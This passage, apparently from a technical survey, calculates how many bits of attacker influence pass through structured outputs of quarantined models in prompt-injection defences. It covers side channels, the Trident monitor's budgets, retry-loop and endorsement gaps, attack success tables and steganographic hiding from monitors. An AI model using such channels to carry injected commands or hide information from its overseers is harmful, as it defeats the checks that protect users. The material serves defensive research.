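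Jacob and colleagues limit arrays (lists of values) to a small length because of such "decoding attacks". The schema also needs a range for each number, and either the decoder or the later check has to enforce it. If the range appears only in the prompt, the model could ignore it if an attacker already controls the model.

The capacity of numeric ranges is easy to calculate. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each product review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. This gives 121 possible pairs, so each review carries at most 6.9 bits and ten reviews carry at most 69. The agent then calculates the median of each score across the reviews. If ordinary code does this and the planner receives only the two medians, each has at most 21 possible values (the whole and half numbers from 0 to 10).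 Together they carry at most 8.8 bits, plus whatever the number of reviews reveals.

An array of n values from a list of k options carries up to n log₂ k bits. The paper's calendar agent reads a correspondent's email and returns an array of suggested times from a fixed list of slots. Seven days of one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. give 63 options, so an array of three slots carries up to 17.9 bits.

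### The capacity of a bug report's handoff

The same paper's bug-fixing agent has a much larger handoff. The quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns a bug category, the expected scope of the fix and a list of suspicious regions of code. It identifies each region by the number of the file in a list made before the run, the region's role, and its first and last lines. For a project with 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each, the capacities are:

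| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category (once per report) | 52 | 5.7 |
| Fix scope (once per report) | 3 | 1.6 |
| File index (per region) | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| Role (per region) | 8 | 3.0 |
| First line (per region) | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Last line (per region) | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Each region carries about 35 bits, and a handoff with five regions carries about 182. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can send the privileged agent to any lines of any files and give it any of 52 explanations of what is wrong there. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading handoff can harm the agent's work.

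A person could check each of the email assistant's four options, but not all 2¹⁸² possible handoffs. The types still keep the attacker's sentences out of the privileged agent's prompt, but knowing that a handoff carries at most 182 bits gives little further assurance.

Designers can reduce the number of bits without removing a field. Rejecting any region whose last line comes before its first saves about 1 bit per region. Replacing line numbers with units that a trusted program has marked out in advance, such as functions, saves more. If each file has at most 30 functions and the model must name one of them, the location within the file takes 4.9 bits instead of 20, and a region carries about 20 bits instead of 35. The privileged agent may then have to read more code to find the fault.

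### Choosing among plans written elsewhere

The bug-fixing agent has another stage that conveys information about the report with far less room for untrusted influence. A separate planning model writes three plans for the fix in ordinary prose. It receives the handoff and a clean copy of the code, but never the bug report. A quarantined judge then reads the plans alongside the bug report and the quarantined model's last reasoning steps and attempted fix, and returns only the number of the best plan.

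That number adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to what the handoff has already conveyed. Longer plans wouldn't change this figure, because the bug report influences only which of the three the privileged agent receives. The judge can't add text to any of the plans, though all three may be poor if the handoff misled the planning model.

The judge compares plan 1 with plan 2, then compares the winner with plan 3. If it reported both results, the planner would see one of four outcomes, or 2 bits of information. Plan 3 wins in two of those outcomes, so reporting only the winner leaves three possible outcomes.

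The email assistant could use the same method to send more helpful replies. The office might write 16 detailed notes for common enquiries and let the quarantined model pick one. The choice would carry 4 bits, however long the notes were.

### Models that return only decisions

In autumn 2026 several companies began to sell typed decision models. These models generate no text and instead return a choice, score or probability over options the caller supplies. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced one called Jev, from TypeSafe AI. A caller sends Jev one or more questions and a "state", which is the material to judge.

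TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the product lists three types of question. A Choice picks an option from a list, a Score rates the state on a rubric, and a "Noul" returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. Choices and Scores also return a probability for each possible answer and a confidence value. According to the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド*, a Choice can have up to 255 options, so the selected option conveys at most just under 8 bits of information.

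OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes a similar service that checks conditions, selects from fixed options, and scores text and images against a rubric. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* documentation describes functions that return the same three kinds of answer for the rows of a database table. Microsoft has released a competing model for tasks such as routing and classification, as Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*.

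*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision model as one that takes a state s, a question q and a set of options O, and returns a probability distribution p(· | s, q, O) over the options from a single pass through the network. Its answer is the option with the highest probability. TypeSafe AI has not disclosed how Jev computes these probabilities, but some open imitations use an ordinary language model. They label the options A, B, C and so on, and end the prompt with "Answer:". They then read the probabilities the model gives to those letters as the next token, and rescale them to add up to 1. This resembles the first step of constrained decoding, except that the program only reads the probabilities and never generates a token.

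For the email assistant, a decision model could replace the quarantined model, and the cap would still be 2 bits if the planner received only the choice. Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true in the sense that it can't return an option the caller didn't supply, but it can still pick the wrong one.

Some questions to decision models allow far more answers than a short list would. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* profile mentions a later addition, the Box question, whose answer is the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image. If the image is 1,000 pixels square and the edges fall on whole pixels, there are about 250 billion possible rectangles, so one answer can carry about 38 bits.

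### Errors and delays

A side signal is anything other than the chosen option that reaches the planner or an observer. If it can take m distinguishable values alongside each of k options, the cap rises from log₂ k to log₂ k + log₂ m bits.

Error messages are the most dangerous side signals because they can contain text. Many validation programs quote the value they rejected, so an error such as "'forward all invoices' is not a permitted value" passes a command from the quarantined model to the planner. The check should replace every error with a fixed code or one of the existing options, and write the details to a log that the planner can't read. In SPA, an error ends the task, and the planner doesn't receive the error or get to revise its plan. This prevents an attacker from shaping the plan through repeated failures, though the attacker can still stop the task.

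A refusal is one more possible outcome, and senders can sometimes cause one on purpose, for example by writing a message longer than the model accepts. Yang and colleagues also tested adding an option that let the model hand a question to a stronger model. The designer has to count this option in k. The stronger model will read the same hostile text, so it needs the same quarantine and list.

The time a model takes to answer can also carry information, because a sender can lengthen it with a longer message or a puzzle that makes a reasoning model think for longer. If the planner sees timestamps and can tell ten delays apart, the email assistant's four possible answers become 40 distinguishable results, so each answer can carry log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. To limit this, the software can release every answer at a fixed time after the message arrives and treat a late answer as "escalate". If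 the planner is ordinary code that never checks a clock, delays don't affect its decisions.

An outside observer may still learn something about the model's choice. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their security guarantee, and note that someone who sees which tools an agent calls may learn a little about confidential data. On an encrypted connection, "escalate" makes a longer packet than "file", so an eavesdropper could tell them apart. Giving the options codes of equal length would prevent this. But no encoding can hide the choice of "reply" from a sender who receives the office's standard note.

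### Probabilities and order

Decision models return probabilities by default, and these can carry much more information than the choice alone. In an example from *Jev 図解ガイド*, a model is asked which team should handle a customer's complaint, and it returns 0.840 for technical support, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales. Three probabilities with three decimal places and a total of 1 have 501,501 possible combinations, so a planner that sees them receives up to 18.9 bits instead of 1.58. The answer to a true/false question carries up to 10 bits instead of 1 if it includes a probability with three decimal places.

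A sender may not be able to control every digit of a probability, but the cap has to count them all. To avoid this, trusted code can use the probabilities and pass on only the result. For example, it could change any answer with a confidence below 0.8 to "escalate", which leaves the email assistant with four possible values, or 2 bits. Passing on the choice with a flag for high or low confidence would give eight values, or 3 bits.

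TypeSafe AI suggests that programs can also sort by the returned values. If the email assistant sorts ten messages by an urgency score and a planner works through them in that order, the order alone can carry log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits, of information, spread across ten senders. Handling the messages in order of arrival removes the model's influence on the order.

Order can carry information within a single answer too. A model can list the five named fields of a structured answer in 120 orders, which can carry 6.9 bits, and it can write the same number as 1, 1.0 or 1.00. The check should read the values and rewrite them in one standard form. If the calendar agent's three suggested times have no ranking, sorting them and rejecting duplicates reduces the capacity from 17.9 to 15.3 bits.

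Yang and colleagues note that a model's scores for options depend on their labels and the order in which it reads them. This doesn't raise the cap, but it could make the model easier to steer, so the trusted party should set the order instead of taking it from, say, a ranking of search results that outsiders can influence.

### Options and stored text from outside

For some tasks, nobody can write the options in advance. The software company .txt describes a coding agent whose decoder lets it open only files that an earlier search returned. The agent can't open a file that doesn't exist, but the search may return a file that an outsider added to the collection. A choice among 16 files carries only 4 bits, but the planner may then read thousands of words from the chosen file.

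Where possible, the planner should receive only the chosen item's position, while the item's text stays in a variable the planner can't read. The bug-fixing agent is less strict. Its quarantined model returns a file's number, which the software replaces with the file's path before the privileged agent sees it. This is safe if the project's owners control the file names, but in a project that accepts files from strangers, a file name can contain an instruction.

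Untrusted text can also bypass the list if it is stored and read later. The calendar agent puts the meeting's description and location in a variable that its privileged agent can't read, and the software copies the variable's contents into the calendar entry. But the privileged agent also reads the user's calendar. A description written by a correspondent could reach the privileged agent the next time it schedules a meeting, unless the software hides descriptions or keeps them marked as untrusted.

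Girrens and Wang built SPA for this problem. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the invoice with its original security label. On Tuesday the planner sees only the stored item's format, the request that produced it and a description the planner wrote on Monday before any tool had fetched the invoice. The plan can retrieve the account number, but it is still marked as untrusted, so SPA rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

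## How influence adds up over many choices

One pick from four options carries at most 2 bits, but the email assistant picks again for every message that arrives. If the planner receives n answers, each from a list of k options, it can see any of k × k × … × k = kⁿ sequences. A whole sequence is in effect one pick from a list of kⁿ options, so the limit on a single pick applies to it too:

min-capacity ≤ log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k.

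Fifty messages with four options each allow 4⁵⁰ sequences (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), which is 50 × 2 = 100 bits.

If 50 strangers write one message each, every stranger has at most 2 of those bits and can use them only on their own message. One person who writes all 50 has up to 100 bits. Email costs almost nothing to send, so the office has to limit n, for example by having a person handle every message after the first 50 each day. The number of messages can also carry information. If it can be anything from 0 to 50, there are about a third more possible sequences of answers, and the cap rises to 100.4 bits.

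The planner may not need the whole sequence of choices. If it only writes a daily report of how many messages got each option, there are 23,426 possible reports for 50 messages, so the report carries at most 14.5 bits.

### When the sum is too high

The figure of 100 bits assumes that senders always get the option they want, but a noisy model gives them less influence. Kawamoto and colleagues study combinations of independent channels, where one channel's outcome does not affect another's once the inputs are fixed. The quarantined model meets this condition if it starts afresh for each message. When each channel also has its own input, the probability of a sequence of answers is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. The column maxima therefore multiply, and so do their sums. Min-capacity is the logarithm of that sum, so the min-capacities add up exactly. In the earlier four-option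 table, the column maxima added up to 2.7, which gives 1.43 bits per message and about 72 bits for 50 messages.

Even 72 bits give a sender far less than full control. If the sender has a random target for each of the 50 messages, the chance of hitting all of them is 0.675⁵⁰, or about 3 in a billion, compared with about 8 × 10⁻³¹ by luck alone.

Several readings of the same message add much less influence than readings of different messages. In the earlier yes/no example, a sender can get the answer they want 90% of the time by using one message for "yes" and another for "no", which gives a min-capacity of 0.85 bits. If the model reads the message three times and reports all three answers, adding the three capacities gives 2.54 bits. The true figure is 0.96 bits, because the sender still chooses between only two messages. If the model always gives the same answer to the same message, the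 second and third readings add nothing.

Capacity also assumes the worst possible prior, but an operator may know more. If the mail server can establish that colleagues the office trusts wrote 40 of the 50 messages, only the other ten can carry an attacker's influence, and the cap falls to 20 bits.

Adding up the leakage measured on typical mail can give a total that is too low. Suppose 80% of messages are harmless, and a model that is right 75% of the time reports whether a message is harmful. After one report of "harmful", the message is still more likely to be harmless (0.20 against 0.15), so the best guess does not change and the min-entropy leakage is zero. Two independent reports of "harmful" do change the best guess. With two reports per message, the overall chance of guessing right rises from 80% to about 86%, which is a leakage of 0.11 bits, even though the leakages of the separate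 reports add up to zero. Capacities are safe to add because each one is the maximum leakage over all priors.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A planner can choose its next question based on the last answer. The email assistant might first ask for one of the four options and, if the answer is "reply", ask which of 16 prepared notes to send. The other three answers lead to no further question, so there are 3 + 16 = 19 possible outcomes, or 4.2 bits. A meter that adds the capacities of the two questions counts 2 + 4 = 6 bits, enough for 64 outcomes.

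The same reasoning works for any set of adaptive questions. They form a tree in which each question splits into one branch per option. With at most n questions and at most k options each, the tree has no more than kⁿ endpoints.

Senders can also adapt, since someone who receives the office's standard note knows that the last message produced "reply" and can word the next one accordingly. This doesn't raise the 72 bits calculated above, because no message produces an option more often than that option's column maximum, however much the sender has learned. But the feedback does help senders find the best wording, so tests with attackers who get no feedback may underestimate the column maxima.

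Adaptive questions matter more when an attacker is using them to extract a secret. Mestel cites work by Mardziel and colleagues showing that an adversary who adapts can learn far more than one who fixes every action in advance. Calculating the most information that n queries can extract is hard in general, and Boreale and Pampaloni proved it NP-hard for one class of systems. A designer who writes the lists of options can avoid this calculation by counting the endpoints of the tree of possible choices.

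### Slow and fast growth

A sequence of choices can carry fewer bits in total than the sum of the most each choice could carry. Mestel analysed how much one user, Bob, can learn about what another user, Alice, does when they share a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states over many steps. At each step, both users send an input and receive an output that can depend on everything so far.

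A user's strategy is a rule for choosing the next input from what that user has seen. Mestel proved that random strategies can't increase the min-capacity. The min-capacity of a deterministic system is log₂ of the largest number of output sequences Bob could see while following one fixed strategy. As the number of steps n grows, this capacity grows either in proportion to n or no faster than the logarithm of n. An efficient algorithm can tell which growth rate a given system has.

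The simplest example is a relay that passes one of two symbols from Alice to Bob at each step, so it carries n bits in n steps. Mestel's other example is a scheduler for a shared resource. Bob has priority until Alice first asks for the resource. Alice then keeps it until she stops asking, and after that Bob has priority permanently. Alice can choose only when to start and when to stop, so she has about n²/2 options over n steps. Over 1,000 steps, the relay carries 1,000 bits and the scheduler carries about 19.

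To apply this result to the email assistant, we can treat the quarantined model as if the sender controlled it, so the system is only the office's ordinary code. An assistant that makes a new pick for every message then behaves like the relay. Suppose it asks only whether each message is urgent, and hands all remaining mail to a person after the first "yes". Fifty messages then allow only 51 outcomes, because any of the 50 could be the first urgent one, or none could be urgent. That is 5.7 bits, compared with 50 bits if the assistant kept asking.

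Mestel calls logarithmic flow safe because it makes guessing a secret only polynomially faster, and linear flow dangerous because it makes guessing exponentially faster. Mestel accepts, though, that the exact amount of flow over a fixed time sometimes matters more than how fast it grows. That seems true of influence, since 19 bits can select one of half a million actions. The result also doesn't cover an assistant whose planner is a language model that samples its output at random, because how flow grows in probabilistic systems is still an open problem.

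### A monitor that keeps a running total

Unlike FIDES, *Trident* keeps a total of the bits its planner receives. Its agent has a planner, a quarantined model and a third model that writes the permissions for each task. An ordinary program called the reference monitor passes everything between them and checks every output.

The third model receives only the user's request, the tool definitions and the root policy, a set of rules that an administrator wrote for all tasks. It finishes before any model reads untrusted data. For the caterer's invoice, it can permit one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the office's vendor records. The monitor fills in the account once the planner has looked up the caterer there. The monitor blocks any payment the planner proposes to the account number in the injected line, because that number came from the email.

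At each step, the planner then proposes a question for the quarantined model, a tool call or a final answer. The quarantined model's answers can contain two kinds of field. A control field has a finite set of allowed values, and the planner receives the value the model chose. A payload field can hold free text, so the monitor seals the text and gives the planner only a handle such as h2, which works like a variable name in the Dual LLM pattern.

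Before a task starts, the administrator sets an influence budget β and a feedback budget σ, both in bits. For each control field, the monitor deducts log₂ of the number of allowed values from β. For the caterer's email, the planner requests one control field for whether there is an invoice (1 bit) and another for which of three vendors on file sent it (1.58 bits). It also requests the amount and a draft reply, which stay sealed and don't reduce β.

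The feedback budget covers the side signal of whether a question or tool call succeeded. An attacker may be able to cause failures, so each report of success or failure uses 1 bit of σ unless information the planner already has determines the outcome. The monitor fixes the number of bits to deduct before it looks at the hidden result, so that the remaining budget doesn't reveal anything about that result. If the remaining budget is too small for a reply, the monitor returns a fixed notice and does not run the action.

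A budget also avoids label creep, a problem with security labels. If the planner's decisions inherited the "untrusted" label of every answer it had read, all its later actions would soon be untrusted and the task would stall. *Trident* keeps the labels on stored data, where they control what can go into a tool call, and uses budgets to limit what can influence the plan.

### At most 2^(β+σ) traces

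The main theorem limits how many different observable traces attacks can produce. A run's trace consists of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies, the executed calls and whether the run finished. It includes the names of handles but not their contents. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's responses stay fixed, all possible attacks together can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different traces, rounded down. When the budgets β and σ are both zero, every attack produces the same trace.

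The first of the two steps in *Trident*'s proof compares two runs that differ only in the untrusted data. The planner starts with the same information in both and its random choices are fixed, so it makes the same proposals until the monitor replies differently. The monitor counts every reply that could differ, so the sequence of counted replies determines the whole trace.

The second step counts these sequences with a tree like the one above. Suppose r bits of budget remain and the next reply has d possible values. The charge c is at least log₂ d, so d is at most 2^c. If each branch can lead to at most 2^(r−c) endpoints, then all the branches together lead to at most

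d × 2^(r−c) ≤ 2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r.

The theorem follows by working backwards from the ends of the tree to its root, where r = β + σ. In the paper's example, β = 3 and σ = 2, so the bound is 32, while the tree for the caterer's invoice has 10 endpoints. One is a failed question, three are forms that report no invoice (one for each vendor), and six lead to a proposed payment, which the monitor either executes or refuses.

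The theorem rests on five assumptions. The monitor sits between every model and every tool, and the planner can't see delays, token counts or private logs. Tools correctly declare what they read and change. The data store passes these dependencies on to everything derived from untrusted data. The root policy stays fixed, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy. Actions run one at a time, and every permitted tool call succeeds. Few real tools can guarantee this success, since a call can fail after the monitor has approved it. The proofs were machine-checked in Lean, a proof assistant, for a formal model of the monitor, but only selected routines of the actual Python program were verified.

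The count excludes sealed text. Two runs that send emails with completely different sealed contents have the same trace, so only the permissions can limit what an attacker puts in such an email. The budgets apply to one task at a time, so an attacker whose text appears in 100 tasks can use up to 100 × (β + σ) bits. But the monitor treats anything that earlier tasks wrote as untrusted, so their influence can't re-enter as trusted data and go uncounted. Agents that work together on one task share a single pair of budgets, because otherwise the bound wouldn't cover all of them.

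### Testing the monitor on tasks that depend on the data

Most existing tests suit agents that plan everything in advance. In AgentDojo, a widely used suite, only 20 of 97 user tasks depend on data the agent reads along the way. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, with 21 in banking, 14 in office work, 6 in Slack and 4 in travel. The request names every action in two tasks. Untrusted content determines a condition or a choice in 22 tasks, and which actions to take and how many in 18. In the remaining three, the request specifies only where to look.

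Each task has one place for an injection, inside content the agent has to read. Each task also has two attacker goals and four styles of injection, which range from a line in the voice of the document's author to a fake error message. One round has 45 clean runs and 360 attacked runs, and the researchers ran three rounds with each of four models. They avoided the newest models because those resist these injections too well to show how much a defence helps.

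| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended, user approves everything | Tasks completed under attack, defended | Approval requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 54.2% | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 64.4% | 1.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 55.2% | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 74.2% | 1.08 |

The third column shows the worst case, in which the user approves every request. If the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded. A user who wrongly approved one in ten of those requests would let through at most 0.6% of attacks. On AgentDojo with gpt-oss-120b, one of 909 attacks succeeded even when the user was careful. That attack had the agent visit a web page, which the root policy allowed without approval.

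The researchers also tried attacks designed for this defence. The best one presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested, and succeeded in 10.0% of runs with GPT-4.1 when the user approved everything. Another attack tried to overwhelm the user with approval requests, but it did not increase the number of requests.

Other defences did worse on either task completion or security. CaMeL, whose planner writes a complete program before reading any data, completed 7.4% of clean runs with GPT-4.1, and no attack on it succeeded. FIDES completed 4.4% under its strict policy. When it could ask for approval, it completed 75.2% of attacked runs with Sonnet 4.5, more than the 64.4% in the table. However, it asked more often, and its planner usually read text derived from untrusted data. Progent, which updates its permissions as tool results arrive, completed 33.9%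 to 68.7% of runs. When every update was approved, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on it succeeded.

Most of the lost tasks in *Trident* were ones where the right actions depend on the content. On these tasks, the agent completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. Of 48 failed runs that the researchers read, only one needed text that the monitor kept sealed. Another 27 failed because the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and 18 because the quarantined model answered wrongly or the planner stopped early. The design costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run on average, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. An average run took 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5.

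### How many bits the runs used

In these experiments the researchers set both budgets too high to stop any run and recorded how many bits each run used. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets of 19 and 5 bits would allow up to 2²⁴ traces, about 17 million, and budgets of 26 and 10 bits would allow up to about 69 billion.

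In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay the cheapest one that could deliver on time. An attacker had added a false account number to one offer. The planner checked whether each offer could meet the deadline, which added 1 bit per offer. Matching the chosen supplier to one of six past transactions, or to none of them, added 2.8 bits. The other 6 bits of the 10.8-bit total came from the number of records in the payment tool's reply, a number that played no part in choosing the supplier.

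The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with both budgets capped at 32 bits. A run that exceeded a cap counted as a failure, and an attack counted as stopped only if the run exceeded a cap before the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1, task completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and attack success with every request approved fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, attack success fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and task completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. The replay gives only an estimate, because the planner might have generated different questions if its input had shown the budget running out.

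Capping each budget at 32 bits still allows up to 2⁶⁴ traces, so the theorem alone would not have ruled out these attacks. The budgets never limited the original runs, and the paper attributes the results in the table to the sealed text, the permissions and the user's review. It suggests that an administrator choose budgets from clean runs of the expected tasks. Using the 95th percentile of those runs gives caps of 39 to 88 bits of influence and 10 to 23 bits of feedback. In the replay, these caps lowered task completion by 1 to 5 points and attack success by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Budgets set this way would mainly catch runs that use far more information than normal.

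### Retries outside the meter

A total is correct only if the monitor counts every answer. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a gap of this kind in CaMeL. CaMeL tracks information inside an interpreter, but the loop that retries failed programs is ordinary code outside it. Each run reveals whether the security policy blocked the program, which is one bit, and many formal guarantees allow one such bit per run. But the loop can repeat the signal without limit, so a program that adapts each attempt to the last could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

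How fast an attacker's influence grows depends on the loop. If the loop repeats one fixed request up to 20 times and stops at the first success, an attacker who controls which attempts fail can choose among only 21 outcomes, or 4.4 bits. If the loop can make a new request after each attempt, whether that attempt succeeded or failed, 20 attempts carry 20 bits.

One repair is to deduct each retry from a budget, as the feedback budget does, and to limit the number of retries. Garby and colleagues instead put the retry loop inside the tracked system. They built the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a security label, and proved its guarantees in Lean. An ordinary retry loop soon gets stuck, because a failed attempt on untrusted data makes every later attempt untrusted. Their agent, Randori, therefore practises on made-up data that no attacker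 can influence. It retries until its program works, then writes a final version and runs that on the real data.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policy checks on and 66.7% with them off. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The comparison favours Randori somewhat, because its tools have less strict policies than CaMeL's. Randori also can't recover if the final program fails on the real data.

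### Endorsements that lead to more endorsements

Once a system has endorsed a value, it may use that value to decide what else to trust. Suppose the email assistant asks whether a message comes from a known supplier and endorses the yes/no answer. If a "yes" causes it to endorse the account number in the same message, a 1-bit answer has let through a long string chosen by the sender. The total capacity of the yes/no answers would not include the information in that string.

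The LLMbda calculus blocks the simplest version of this problem, because code that runs because of an untrusted value produces results that keep the untrusted label, so it can't make anything trusted. But once an earlier endorsement has removed the label from that value, code that depends on it can endorse other data without this restriction.

To fix this, Garby and colleagues add an "endorsed bit" to the labels. Values that became trusted through endorsement are marked E, and values that never needed endorsement are unmarked. The mark spreads to everything that depends on the value and can't be removed. Code written by a model can endorse values only with a new function, which stops the program if its input already carries E. In the supplier example, the "yes" carries E. The attempt to endorse the account number depends on that "yes", so it also involves E and fails.

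Existing checks for trusted data need a small change so that they accept values marked E. The authors expect the restriction to barely affect their banking agent, because its programs never endorse a value derived from an earlier endorsement. They have not yet formally defined what the endorsed bit guarantees, and it doesn't limit how much untrusted influence a single endorsement lets through. To limit that, they offer a second function, which endorses a value only if it is on a fixed list of n values and so lets through at most log₂ n bits. The banking agent can't use this function for account numbers and payment amounts, so for those the authors rely on an explicit bit budget and on the user's decision to delegate the payment.

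### Approved values in new combinations

People can endorse values too, and their approvals can combine in ways nobody intended. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory by asking the user to confirm an untrusted value before a sensitive tool can use it. The agent can later reuse that exact value with the same tool without asking again. The confirmation is not tied to the value's position in the call, the task, the time or the other values in the call.

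Suppose a user has confirmed the account numbers and amounts on ten different invoices. The user saw ten payments, but the confirmed values allow 100 pairs of account and amount. A dishonest supplier who sent the smallest invoice could try to get the agent to pay the largest amount into their own account. The user would have confirmed both values but never approved paying that amount to that supplier.

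The fix is to have the user approve whole calls. In *Trident*, the user sees every argument of a proposed call, and the monitor keeps those arguments fixed until the call runs. Each approval allows the call to run once, so the agent has to ask again to repeat it. Users therefore see more requests than they would with reusable confirmations.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant to compare two kinds of approval for an agent that answers email. In the first, the user's approval of a reply permits the next email the agent sends, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can then make the agent send private data before the reply. That email uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user approved.

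In the second, the approval permits only the exact reply. An injected call goes through only if the private data is identical to that reply, and an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing extra. But when the two are identical, the reply is sent one step early, so an attacker who can time the messages learns whether the private data matches the approved reply, as Dongol shows. The fixed release times described earlier would hide this timing difference.

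## How much more free text can carry

Suppose the email assistant's quarantined model wrote the planner a short summary of each message instead of picking one of four options. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A 200-token summary, roughly a long paragraph, can then carry up to

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,322 bits.

That is as much information as 1,661 picks from the four options can carry, since each pick carries at most 2 bits. Free text is in effect also a pick from a list, but the list has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to vet in advance. Allowing shorter summaries as well adds less than 0.0001 bits, because almost all possible texts have the full length.

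### How much of the ceiling a reply uses

Most of those 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts are gibberish that a model would almost never write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) both describe how much a model's output can vary with a branching factor B, the number of equally likely choices per token that would give the same total uncertainty. A reply of N tokens then has an entropy of N log₂ B bits. If B were 2, a 200-token reply would have an entropy of 200 bits, and if B were 1.2, about 53 bits. The choice of where to stop also carries information, so *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) measures the entropy of length and content together. A model that could only recite one fixed 200-token paragraph, but could stop after any token, could still convey log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

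Language models often give nearly all the probability to one token. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the points where ordinary programs call a language model. In one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, the model gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability. When one token has a 99% probability, the entropy is at most 0.25 bits, even if the other 1% is spread evenly over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary. At that rate, 200 tokens carry at most about 50 bits.

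These low figures measure H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains in the output once the message is known, so they don't limit a sender's influence. Mutual information is H(Y) minus H(Y|X), which means that for a given H(Y), a more predictable model gives the sender more control. Suppose a message tells the quarantined model to repeat a long random string, and the model does so. Each copied token is almost fully predictable from the message and the tokens before it, so the entropy per token is close to zero, yet every token carries information from the sender to the planner.

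Entropy per token limits how much a hostile model can hide in a normal-looking reply. If an observer knows the message and how an honest model would answer it, the hostile model has to produce each reply as often as the honest one would to avoid detection, so it can't hide more bits than the entropy of the honest model's reply.

With a less demanding observer, the amount depends on how the bits are hidden. In an example from *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), the same 67-token reply about debugging Python carried 67 hidden bits under one encoding and 2 under another, which relied on synonyms. The receiver recovered every bit in both cases. A reply of that length can carry at most about 1,113 bits, so having to look natural removed at least 94% of the capacity here. At the same rates, a 200-token reply would carry about 200 bits under the first encoding, or 100 times the cap for four options, and about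 6 bits under the second, or three times the cap.

A sender who wants to take over the planner may not need to hide anything, because if only another model reads the summary, no person will notice that it looks odd.

### Choosing a meaning and supplying one

A count of bits doesn't measure what the planner does with them. When the email assistant's planner receives the number 3, it escalates the message because the office decided beforehand that 3 means "escalate". A sender who controlled 1,661 picks could send as many bits as a full summary, but each pick could only make the planner ignore, file, reply to or escalate a message.

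A summary's meaning depends on how the planner reads it. If the planner is a language model, the summary can name an action that the office never considered, supply an address for it, and give a plausible reason. The planner is then vulnerable to prompt injection, as the quarantined model is.

The influence of free text therefore depends as much on what receives it as on its format. A planner made of ordinary code could store the same 200 tokens in a file and never act on them. The text would then carry 3,322 bits into the file but have no influence on the next step.

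### Outputs between a list and free text

Many useful outputs fall between a short list and a paragraph. The table shows the most information several of them can carry, and whether a sender could use them to write something a model would read as an instruction.

| Output | Most bits it can carry | Room for an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 2 | No |
| Template with slots of 10, 7 and 4 options | 8.1 | No |
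| Order number with two letters and six digits | 29.3 | No |
| 11 lower-case letters or spaces | 52.3 | Yes, in plain words |
| 64-bit integer | 64 | Only in code |
| 50 integers from 0 to 255 | 400 | Only in code |
| 200 tokens of text | 3,322 | Yes, in plain words |

An output that can carry more bits isn't necessarily more dangerous. A string of 11 letters and spaces carries at most 52.3 bits, but it can contain the command "Delete logs". A 64-bit integer can carry more, but a reader would have to decode it to recognise a command. A short length limit on a string is therefore weak protection. Requiring a fixed pattern is better, because an order number with a set layout of letters and digits has no room for a sentence.

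A long array of integers can act much like free text when a language model reads it, because the model might decode the numbers into letters, as it might with a single long integer. Fifty numbers from 0 to 255, for example, can encode 50 characters of English in ASCII. But if ordinary code only adds the numbers up, the sender can change only the total.

A template lets the assistant write whole sentences while the sender chooses only the details. The office might write "Your [product] will arrive on [day] by [carrier]" and list 10 products, 7 days and 4 carriers. The quarantined model can then produce 280 sentences, or 8.1 bits. A person could read them all in a few minutes, which is worthwhile because a combination can be false or costly even when each part is fine. Even one free-text slot undoes this protection. If the template begins "Dear [name]" and the name can be any 30 letters and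 spaces, that slot alone carries up to 143 bits and can hold an instruction.

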